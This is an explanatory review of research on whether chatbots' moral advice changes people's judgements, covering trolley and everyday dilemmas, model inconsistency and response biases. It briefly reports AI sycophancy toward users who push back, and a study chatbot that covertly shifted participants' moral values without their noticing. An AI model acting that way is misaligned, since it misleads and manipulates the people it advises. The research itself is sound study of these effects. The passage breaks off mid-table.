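# How moral advice from AI systems influences people's moral judgements and decisions

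## What does it mean for an AI adviser to influence a moral decision?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude what they ought to do, including whether to break a promise or how much they owe an ageing parent. An AI adviser is an AI system that a person consults in this way before deciding. Usually it is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to write fluent replies. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have begun to study whether such advice changes what people judge to be right and what they then do. Their results are mixed, partly because "influence" can mean several different things.

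An office worker notices that a colleague pads his expenses. He claims taxi fares for journeys he walked and enters dinners with his wife as client meals, perhaps £60 a month in all. She likes him, and he covered her shifts when her father was ill. She asks a chatbot whether she should report him. It might reply in any of these ways:

| Kind of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Yes, report him." |
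| Practical reasons | "Yes, report him. The finance team audits claims every spring, and if it learns that you knew, your own job is at risk." |
| Fairness | "Yes, report him. Everyone else claims only what they spent, and it is unfair that he takes more from a budget you all share." |
| Loyalty | "Yes, report him. Loyalty to your team means protecting the people he is cheating, even when the cheat is a friend." |

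Every reply gives the same verdict, meaning the option the adviser recommends. Three of the replies add a justification, meaning the reasons for the verdict. The two about fairness and loyalty state those reasons in terms of moral values, which is called value-laden framing. The same value can be used to support opposite verdicts. Loyalty is her best reason for keeping quiet, but the reply uses it as a reason for speaking up. A chatbot could also use fairness to argue for keeping quiet, by writing that it would be unfair to single him out when the managers do the same.

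### What a person can take over from advice

Suppose the fairness reply influences her. She may adopt its verdict and think that she ought to report him. She may also adopt its reason, so that when her sister asks why, she talks about the shared budget. The reply may also change how she judges other people, so that when a neighbour cheats on a parking permit a month later, she applies the same standard without asking anybody. And she may act on the advice and file the report.

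None of these guarantees the others. She can agree that she ought to report him and never do it. She can report him to protect her own job while still thinking it a shabby way to treat a friend. She can accept the point about fairness but conclude that she should speak to him first and give him the chance to pay the money back. An experiment that records only her verdict will miss these differences.

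*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI system, describes users who seem to have adopted more than the AI's verdicts. In one group of conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, people repeatedly asked whether they were doing the right thing about matters such as spending, dating and substance use. Many adopted the AI's moral language and the commitments it prescribed as their own standards. Transcripts are limited evidence, because they show what users typed but not what they believed beforehand or did afterwards.

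A person may change her mind because she defers to the adviser or because the adviser's reasons convince her. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) draw this distinction in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Deference means adopting a view because the adviser holds it. Most people who believe that matter has more than four phases believe it on a physicist's word, and sensibly so. In their contrasting example, a friend talks you out of an expensive mountain bike by reminding you that you only want to ride five flat, paved miles to work. You don't have to consider your friend an authority on bicycles, because once you hear the reason you can see for yourself that the bike is wrong for you. The two can also mix, as when you find the reason fairly good and the friend fairly reliable.

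In the expenses case, the bare verdict gives the office worker no reason to act except that the chatbot said so. If people follow bare verdicts as readily as verdicts with reasons, they seem to be deferring to the adviser, and Landes and colleagues use this as one indicator of deference. The indicator is imperfect because "Yes, report him" might prompt her to act on reasons she had already thought of. Whether she is deferring or acting on her own reasons matters to philosophers, many of whom think deference is a poor way to form moral beliefs even when the adviser is right.

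### Rules, outcomes and the trolley cases

Much of the research sorts moral judgements into two kinds. Deontological judgements are based on whether an act respects moral rules and duties, and utilitarian judgements on which act would bring about the most well-being overall. Either kind of reasoning could lead the office worker to either decision about the expenses. On deontological grounds, she might settle on a duty of honesty to her employer or a duty of gratitude to a man who helped her. On utilitarian grounds, she would weigh the money and the effect on office morale against what dismissal would do to his family.

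Philosophers devised the trolley problem to show where utilitarian and deontological theories disagree. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch version, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In both versions, one person dies to save five, so a utilitarian who considers only the number of deaths must judge them alike. A deontologist can allow pulling the lever but forbid pushing the man, on the ground that pushing uses his body as a tool for saving the others. Many people who would pull the lever would refuse to push the man.

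Cases like these, in which harming one person would save several, are called sacrificial dilemmas. They suit experimenters because they offer two clear options and divide opinion, but they are remote from what people ask chatbots about. Landes and colleagues point out that hardly anyone has to decide whether to sacrifice a stranger, while everyone faces everyday dilemmas. These are ordinary conflicts of obligation or interest, some as small as whether to offer a partner the last slice of pizza. The office worker's problem is of this kind. Unlike a participant judging a fictional trolley case, she knows the man and will have to live with her choice. Advice that shifts opinions about the footbridge may therefore affect hers less or more, and we can only find out which through experiments on everyday cases.

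A single answer about the footbridge also reveals little about a person's general outlook. To measure that outlook, researchers estimate moral inclination, which is how strongly someone's answers across many dilemmas follow deontological or utilitarian considerations. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 20 dilemmas and scored each inclination separately, so one score could rise without the other falling.

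### How many people ask

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). In a July 2025 survey of 2,189 British adults, 18% said they had at some point used AI for advice about personal problems (Ipsos, *Public opinion towards AI*, 2025). *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots* (Ngo, 2026) reports a share of about one in five in Singapore, based on a survey of 3,713 residents.

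Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, a category that included help with important decisions. A quarter used them for deep conversation, with religion and morality among the examples. Respondents came from an online panel and 93% had tried a chatbot, so they are probably keener on the technology than the country as a whole.

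In a May 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, 27% of online adults in the United States said they use AI for social or emotional purposes. Of these, 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, which is about one in seven of all online adults.

Counts of conversations give much smaller numbers than surveys. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a random sample of a million conversations with the company's chatbot, and in roughly 6% people were asking what they should do in their own lives. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found that 92 of 10,000 opening messages (0.9%) from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, sought advice. In 23 of the 92, the writer faced a clash between important values. These figures are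 compatible with the surveys, because a survey counts everyone who has ever asked for advice, even if most of their conversations are about other things, such as recipes or computer code.

It is harder to say how much of this is moral advice. Anthropic's researchers sorted the requests for guidance into nine subjects, including ethics, but counted each conversation only under its most prominent subject. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76%. The padded expenses would probably have counted as a career question. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked 695 American adults, "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" People who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often. The correlation was a little over 0.3 in both of their studies, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect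 one. The main reason seems to be that religious people seek moral advice more often from all sorts of sources.

None of these figures shows that the advice had any effect. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed a user's mind, or whom the user would otherwise have asked.

### Two opposed expectations

Earlier psychology research gave reason to expect that AI advice would have very little influence. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies on driving, parole, medicine and war. People found it less acceptable for a machine than for a human to make life-and-death decisions, even when the machine's decision turned out well, partly because they saw machines as unable to fully think or feel. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the wider tendency to distrust and discount algorithms'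 recommendations. If it extends to chatbots, we should expect the office worker to disregard the advice.

Bigman and Gray mainly studied people's reactions to machines that make moral decisions. People were less averse when the machine only advised and a human made the final decision. A chatbot that recommends reporting a colleague is also only advising, so these results are weaker evidence against its influence than they first appear. People still express distrust of AI moral advisers in ratings, but they may still follow the advice.

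Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, expect the opposite. A dilemma is uncomfortable because each option has a moral downside, and advice offers an easy way out. On this account, the source of the advice hardly matters. The office worker wants to stop thinking about the problem, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Krügel and colleagues did not measure this motive. They inferred it from finding that people followed advice about equally whether or not it came with reasons, and whether it came from a chatbot or a moral adviser.

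Lyu and colleagues give another reason to expect influence. People often resist moral persuasion because they suspect the persuader of an ulterior motive, and a machine may seem to have none. Even people who dislike the idea of moral advice from machines could still take it when they can't decide what to do.

### How researchers measure influence

The simplest experiment gives different people opposite advice. Imagine that 200 participants read about the padded expenses. A computer randomly assigns 100 of them to receive advice to report the colleague and the other 100 to receive advice to keep quiet. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in everything else. Suppose 65% of the first group and 45% of the second then judge that she should report him, a difference of 20 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance makes that estimate rough, and the true difference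 could plausibly be anything from about 6 to 34 points.

Even a precise estimate of the gap would not show how much each kind of advice contributed to it. The experiment also needs a control group that receives no advice. If 64% of the controls favour reporting, nearly all of the gap came from the advice to keep quiet. If 55% do, the two kinds of advice had equally large effects.

A control group matters just as much when two kinds of advice lead to similar decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Their average donations were £25.80, £28.30 and £30.40 respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. Without the third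 group, the similar donations could have meant that both kinds of advice worked equally well. Because people who received no advice also donated a similar amount, it is more likely that neither kind had much effect.

Researchers can also record each person's judgement before and after the advice. This shows whose judgement changed and in which direction, which a comparison of group averages cannot show. However, someone who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. People also change their answers somewhat when asked twice, even without advice, so this design still needs a comparison group.

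When participants answer on a scale, researchers often report the difference as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). In Bigman and Gray's first study, people rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. The average was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program, and the combined standard deviation of the two groups was about 0.955. Dividing the gap of 1.53 by 0.955 gives a *d* of 1.60. This is a very large effect, given that Bigman and Gray treated 0.5 as medium when planning their studies.

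A large effect size (*d*) on a rating does not imply a large effect on anything else. Maier and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than human advisers (*d* = 0.92), but their donations did not differ.

A harder problem is the demand effect, in which participants change their answers to match what they think the experimenter wants. Someone who reads a dilemma, receives advice and is then asked for a judgement can easily work out what the study is about. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because each group may try to please the experimenter by leaning towards the advice it received. Lyu and colleagues worried about a related problem, that people might comply outwardly without changing their real attitudes. They therefore tested participants again two weeks after the conversations, with no chatbot present, and treated a lasting shift as a sign of real change.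 The delay helps, but participants who remember what the chatbot argued for could still repeat it to please the experimenter.

Real stakes also help guard against participants giving more just to please the researchers. In Maier and colleagues' lottery, a participant who gave more than she wanted to would have lost the extra money if she won.

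## What moral advice do AI systems give, and how consistent is it?

In most experiments on AI advice, the researchers choose the advice beforehand so that they know what each participant has read. Outside experiments, an office worker who asks a model about a colleague's expenses gets whatever it generates, and she might have got different advice if she had phrased the question differently or asked another model. So it matters what models tend to recommend, and how much their recommendations depend on details that should make no difference.

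### Verdicts, hedging and refusals

In December 2022, ChatGPT gave contradictory answers to the trolley problem. By January 2025, according to Krügel and colleagues, it reliably recognised the dilemma and no longer took either side, but they mention this in passing and give no counts.

AI systems often drop that neutrality when told to answer only yes or no. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) put the switch and footbridge cases to two OpenAI models from 2024, a thousand times each, with that instruction. GPT-4o chose to pull the lever in 41.5% of its answers and chose not to in 30.7%. In most of the rest, it avoided choosing and wrote about how hard the choice was. o1-mini, which OpenAI designed to reason at length before answering, chose to pull the lever 99.2% of the time. GPT-4o never agreed to push the man off the footbridge, while o1-mini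 agreed in 40.1% of its answers and refused to respond in 33.1%.

Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that better reasoning may make models' answers more utilitarian. Their study can't establish this because it used only one prompt per dilemma and compared only two models, which may differ in other ways. The results do show that a company can reverse its chatbot's moral advice by releasing a new version, perhaps unintentionally.

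Refusals can be just as shallow. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, which occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then sent a standard message asking the model to pick an option.

Developers also set rules about when a model should withhold opinions or moral comment. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, discourages it from sharing personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion. It also discourages moralising at people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. Neither rule would stop Claude from answering the office worker, who asked for guidance on a problem that isn't politically contested.

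Whether a model gives a verdict seems to depend largely on whether the prompt demands a decision. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty established dilemmas. When the prompt asked for a decision in the model's own words, 97.5% of about 23,000 replies chose one course of action. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four somewhat older models by giving them, without any instructions, people's accounts of their own quarrels. About 21% of those replies gave no verdict, and many offered sympathy and practical suggestions. The comparison is only rough because the models and dilemmas differed.

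At the other extreme, *Who's in Charge?* describes long live conversations in which the AI told people what they "should" and "must" do without asking what they valued.

### Which values the advice expresses

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, is the largest count of values in real conversations. It covers 308,210 conversations from February 2025 in which Claude's reply required judgement and did not rest mainly on facts. The researchers used Claude to label the values in each reply, counting any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to shape it. The most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), which mostly concern how to do a job well.

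Claude expressed more distinctly moral values when the subject made them relevant. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "harm prevention" when Claude resisted a request. Claude resisted strongly in only 3.0% of conversations. When people asked about relationships or their own wellbeing, it typically acknowledged their concern and then suggested another way of looking at it. Most of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 models, so these findings mostly describe models that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

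A newer comparison, *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), covers GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It examined the alternatives that people and models proposed to dilemmas with only two options. In the expenses case, for example, the office worker could give her colleague a week to repay the money. The table shows the percentage share of some of the values behind the alternatives in dilemmas about advising.

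| Value | People | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 20.0 | 22.7 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Protection | 20.0 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Truthfulness | 11.3 | 6.7 | 14.7 | 7.3 |
| Care | 10.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Respect | 1.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 7.3 |

Justice came first or joint first in every column. Respect was rare in people's proposals but common in the models'. Truthfulness made up about twice as large a share of Claude's proposals as of GPT-5's, so the office worker's choice of chatbot may affect which values she hears about.

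### The same conflict told differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how stable models' verdicts are by changing how a story was told, or how the model was asked to judge it, while keeping the moral conflict the same. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask, "Am I the Asshole?" GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or whether there was too little information to decide. Another model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and found that all preserved the central conflict.

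| What changed | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface detail | A different time of day | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | The story retold in the third person | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | Explanation first, then verdict | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | Moved to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation | 22.5% |
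| No instructions | The model replies freely to the post | 55.0% |

Models also sometimes give different verdicts on the same post. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the original posts three times, the three verdicts did not all match in 8.3% of cases on average. Surface edits made no detectable difference beyond this background variation, while changing the point of view had a much larger effect. The new versions also dropped the forum's slang, which may account for part of that larger effect, because a model may judge a post differently once it no longer reads like one from that forum.

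In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. At first, three of the four models returned verdicts that blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." After that change, three models returned verdicts against him, and Claude's explanation described him as "paternalistic". Across all the posts, such self-justification slightly increased the share of verdicts against the narrator. This may be reasonable, since a man who sees nothing to question in his own conduct has revealed something about himself. A verdict that changes because the post has been rewritten from the first person to the third is harder to defend.

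Verdicts were least stable in close cases. When a model had originally blamed no one, rewriting the post changed its verdict 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other party. People can therefore expect fairly steady advice on clear-cut problems but not on finely balanced ones, where they may need it most.

The last three rows of the table need more caution than the first three because they come from a smaller sample in which van Nuenen and Sachdeva deliberately included equal numbers of each kind of verdict. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those are the stable ones, so the smaller sample exaggerates how often the verdict on an ordinary post would change. The 55.0% figure also depends on sorting free-form replies into categories, and two people who sorted them agreed only 66% of the time. The effect of instructions is still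 too large to dismiss. Even models designed to reason before answering changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the same sample.

Smaller changes of format can also affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers shifted when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold up.

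### Doing nothing and answering "no"

Some of this inconsistency has a direction. People often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by standing by, a tendency called omission bias. A model with this bias would advise the office worker to do nothing, whatever doing nothing leads to:

- She has not reported him. Should she file a report? The model answers "no", and he goes unreported.
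- Her report will go out tonight unless she withdraws it. Should she withdraw it? The model answers "no", and the finance team finds out.

Yes–no bias is a lean towards one of the two words, whatever that word happens to mean:

- Should she report him? The model answers "no", which means that she should keep quiet.
- Should she keep quiet? The model answers "no", which means that she should report him.

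Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for both biases in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. They also leaned towards "no" even when the question was reworded to reverse what "no" meant. The human participants did not. In the cooperation problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, the models gave more altruistic answers than people. Similarly, the model in Maier and colleagues' lottery study gave everything to charity when asked alone.

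A second study, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, again found both biases in the models, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. A third study used everyday conflicts of the kind people post on Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate, and found both biases in the models but neither in people.

The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. Neither the version trained only to predict text nor one trained further on data from psychology experiments showed either bias strongly, but the version trained to be a chatbot showed both. This suggests that chatbot training introduced the biases, at least in Llama. One possible reason is that people rate replies one at a time during training, so they can't notice when two answers conflict.

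The models in those studies date from 2024, and results from newer tests are more mixed. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines omission bias as choosing inaction in both versions of a dilemma, although inaction leads to opposite outcomes. In one version of such a dilemma, a friend will put an injured deer out of its misery only if told to, and in the other, the friend will do so unless stopped. Across 218 pairs, the rate of omission bias was 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.9% for Grok 4.3. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, had the highest rate, at 55.0%. Grok chose to intervene in both versions more often (14.7%) than it chose inaction in both, so not every model leans towards inaction.

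These rates are higher than users would see on typical dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. For pairs drawn at random from the wider pool, Claude's rate was 8.3% and Grok's 5.1%. Choosing inaction also always meant answering "no", so a bias towards the word "no" would look like a bias towards inaction.

The ambiguity matters because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is biased towards answering "no". Huang asked models both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, and varied the order of the answer options. With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale where 0 means no bias and −1 means the strongest possible bias towards "no", though this estimate is based on fewer usable answers than planned. Most of the bias came from the word itself, and the rest came from "no" being the last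 option listed. Extended reasoning moved the score 0.70 closer to zero.

GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same measure, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model leaned markedly (+0.42) towards affirming whatever the question proposed. So newer models can still be biased, and a test for one form of the bias can miss another.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same lean towards "no" in earlier models. Rewording neutral A-or-B questions in English as yes-or-no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

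Prompts can reduce or worsen these inconsistencies. When Lee and colleagues told eight models to reason step by step before answering, average omission bias fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, although the share of cases in which models intervened both times rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it raised omission bias to 40.4%. Lee and colleagues suspect that once a model has answered "no", its later reasoning tends to support that answer.

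### When several models confer

Some systems have several models discuss a question before they answer, and the discussion can change the advice. Suppose, with invented ratings, that a model considers pushing the man off the footbridge:

- Alone, it rates the push 3 out of 7 for moral acceptability.
- After a discussion with a copy of itself, it rates the push 4.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, rate moral dilemmas alone and in discussions between two or three copies of the same model. All six became more utilitarian in discussion, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Where someone had to harm a person directly, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. It had no significant effect where the harm was indirect, as when someone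 pulls a lever to divert a trolley.

Human groups also become more utilitarian when they deliberate, and earlier research traced this to closer attention to consequences. In groups of models, the shift seemed to come from weaker attention to moral rules or from treating strangers and familiar people more impartially, depending on the model. Someone chatting with a single model would not encounter this effect, but tests of single models would not predict the advice of a system that used several.

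### From test questions to live advice

Most of these measurements come from prompts that demand a verdict, which can make them misleading about ordinary use. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's smaller sample, models put the fault on the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in only 9.2% when they replied freely to the same posts. The first figure therefore overstates how often users who simply paste in their story would be told they were in the wrong.

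Free replies can also be more dependable than one-word answers. Huang's models stated decisions in their own words that agreed closely with their numerical ratings of the same options (typical correlation 0.87). The office worker is probably less exposed to yes–no bias if she gets a paragraph of advice, but she could still encounter omission bias, since a paragraph can recommend doing nothing as easily as a single word can.

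Users can also add details, object and ask again, whereas each of Huang's trials was a separate request with no history. Anthropic found that people pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, and that when they did, Claude was more prone to sycophancy (undue agreement with the user).

Familiar test questions are also a problem, because a model's training text may include them along with people's answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four older models matched people's judgements on 30 published scenarios, but not on versions with small wording changes that altered the meaning. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about equally.

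ChatGPT's caution about the trolley problem may also not extend to other moral questions. Krügel and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained to decline moral advice can still fail to identify a question as moral. The office worker mentions expense claims, a finance team and a colleague, so a model could easily treat her question as one about her career.

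## Do people adopt the moral verdict an AI gives them?

Some people adopt the moral verdict an AI gives them. When researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give the groups opposite advice from an AI, the groups usually end up with different moral judgements. The difference ranges from about ten to more than fifty percentage points, and some of this variation probably comes from the methods the researchers used.

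### The first ChatGPT experiment

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways and started a new conversation each time so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. ChatGPT gave some answers in favour of the sacrifice and some against it. The researchers kept three answers on each side and used them a week later as the advice in an experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023).

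The 1,851 participants were US residents recruited online. Each read either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley problem, along with a screenshot of one question and its answer. Some were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human." Others read the same answer but were told it came from a moral adviser. Participants then judged whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. There were 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two named sources and three versions of each answer.

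These are the shares who approved of pushing the man off the bridge:

| Named source | Advice for pushing | Advice against pushing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Moral adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 points |

ChatGPT's advice therefore decided which side the majority took. Advice also shifted judgements in the switch case, whichever source participants thought it came from.

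Krügel and colleagues concluded that naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference. In the bridge case, though, the effect was 17 points smaller for ChatGPT than for the moral adviser, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Krügel and colleagues repeated the bridge case with new participants in May 2023 and found effects of 43 points for ChatGPT and 57 for the moral adviser. When they removed the reasons from the advice, the gap shrank to 5 points (54 and 59). People may therefore discount moral advice slightly when they know it came from a chatbot, but it still has most of its influence.

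### Do people notice the influence?

After giving their judgement, participants said whether they would have made the same one without the advice. In the 2023 experiment, 80% said they would have.

That figure doesn't show by itself that people underestimated the influence. If 44% would have approved of pushing the man without advice, then ChatGPT's advice in favour changed 19 judgements in every 100, raising approval to 63%. Its advice against also changed 19 in every 100, lowering approval to 25%. In that case, 81% of people would have judged the same without advice, which is almost exactly what participants said.

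Krügel and colleagues found better evidence by combining each person's judgement with their answer about whether the advice had influenced it. This showed how people thought they would have judged without advice. Because the advice was assigned at random, these hypothetical judgements should have been about the same in both groups if people had recognised its influence. But people who had read advice for the sacrifice were more likely than those who had read advice against it to believe that they would have approved of the sacrifice anyway. This happened in both dilemmas and with both sources of advice. Many of the people whose judgement the advice had changed therefore seem not to have known it.

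The office worker could likewise follow a chatbot's advice to report her colleague and sincerely believe she would have done so anyway. Participants also thought other people were easier to sway. Only 67% thought the others would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. People who thought the advice came from a moral adviser made the same mistake, so none of this is unique to chatbots.

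Interviews give some idea of what such influence feels like. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 165 people in Russia to judge 18 dilemmas either alone or after hearing other answers, which went against common moral opinion on 12 of them. Some participants heard these answers from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. Others heard them from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI's, which gave its verdicts either alone or with a sentence or two of reasons. One participant who had heard the reasons acknowledged "something of a hint" from the AI but felt that "the authorship was mine".

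Participants answered aloud and then wrote an answer on their own form. Among those who had heard the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often agreed with the group only for show. The figure was 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't, which suggests that people felt no need to pretend to agree with a machine.

Venerina and colleagues also report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, and that verdicts without reasons had less effect. This result is hard to rely on because they describe their conformity score as the distance from the control group's answers, but treat a small distance as a sign of conformity. Someone who followed unusual advice should have ended up further from the control group.

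People can also fail to notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. Their judgements moved in the intended direction after conversations with the persuasive chatbot (*d* between 0.74 and 1.58) but did not change after those with the control. Participants were unaware of the persuasive intent and rated the two chatbots as equally convincing.

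### Problems with the first experiment

The 38-point effect in the bridge case is based on only 767 participants, 41% of those who took part. These were the people who correctly answered two multiple-choice questions at the end of the study, about who had given the advice and which side it had taken. Krügel and colleagues had announced before collecting any data that they would exclude everyone else, so they didn't choose this rule to improve the result, but it could still have exaggerated the effect.

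The reason is the order of the questions. Participants gave their moral judgement before they were checked on what they remembered, according to the questionnaire reproduced in an earlier version of the paper, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). Someone who had barely read the advice might later assume that it agreed with their own view. People who guessed this way would fail the check only if they disagreed with the advice, so the check would remove more of the people who disagreed.

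An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the advice has no effect, and 40% of people approve of pushing the man whatever advice they read. Suppose also that everyone who agrees with the advice passes the check, but only half of those who disagree do.

| | Approve and pass | Disapprove and pass | Approval among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people advised to push | 40 | 30 | 57% |
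| 100 people advised not to push | 20 | 60 | 25% |

The researchers would find a difference of 32 points even though nobody had changed their mind. There is no evidence that memory errors in the real experiment were this lopsided, and the advice probably did have some effect. But the true effect among all 1,851 participants could be well below 38 points. Reporting the results for everyone would have helped to show how large it was.

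The experiment also lacked a control group that received no advice, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the advice for pushing the man and how much from the advice against it. Earlier research had found that most people oppose pushing him, which suggests that the advice in favour accounted for much of the difference, but that research used different samples.

Finally, participants read a screenshot of somebody else's conversation. They hadn't asked the question and couldn't reply, so they may have taken the advice more or less seriously than someone who had sought it.

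### Selling a laptop to your uncle

Landes and colleagues turned to everyday dilemmas in the first of their three studies. They analysed answers from 189 people in the UK, after excluding 13 others who failed an attention check. Each participant considered six choices between a selfish option and a generous one. In one, somebody has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

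GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The altruistic advice on the laptop began with "Honoring your promise to your uncle" and then discussed trust and integrity. The egoistic advice recommended selling it online to "capitalize on a fair market opportunity" and predicted that the uncle would understand. Each participant received only one kind of advice throughout. Some were told that it came from ChatGPT-4o, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, an invented adviser with a PhD in philosophy.

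Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point slider running from the egoistic option to the altruistic one. Those who had read egoistic advice answered about 13 points closer to the egoistic end. Given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly be from about 5 to 21 points.

The effect of the advice did not differ detectably between the two named sources, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. The estimated difference was about 2 points, but the data are compatible with one source having an effect roughly 10 points larger than the other's, which is large compared with the overall effect of 13 points. So the study found no evidence that people discount advice from an AI, but it was too small to rule out a moderate discount.

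Landes and colleagues did not preregister this study, so they did not publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, pick one that favours their hypothesis. This is a modest concern here because the main comparison was simple and the result was clear (p = 0.001). The effect was also uneven. Among people who thought ChatGPT had advised them, later tests found a clear difference in only three of the six dilemmas, although each test used only part of the sample.

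This study also had no group without advice, so the egoistic advice may have made people more selfish, the altruistic advice may have made them more generous, or both.

### Four studies with German participants

*What Should (A)I Do?*, Julius Wolff's 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reports four online studies that help answer this question. ChatGPT wrote the advice, which Wolff presented as coming from either an AI or a human. The first two studies also included people who received no advice.

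One study used 20 everyday dilemmas from the same collection as the laptop case, with 754 participants. Wolff reports the results as odds. Converted into percentages for a typical participant and dilemma, the shares choosing the egoistic option were as follows:

| Advice | From an AI | From a human source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% |
| Altruistic | 31% | 27% |
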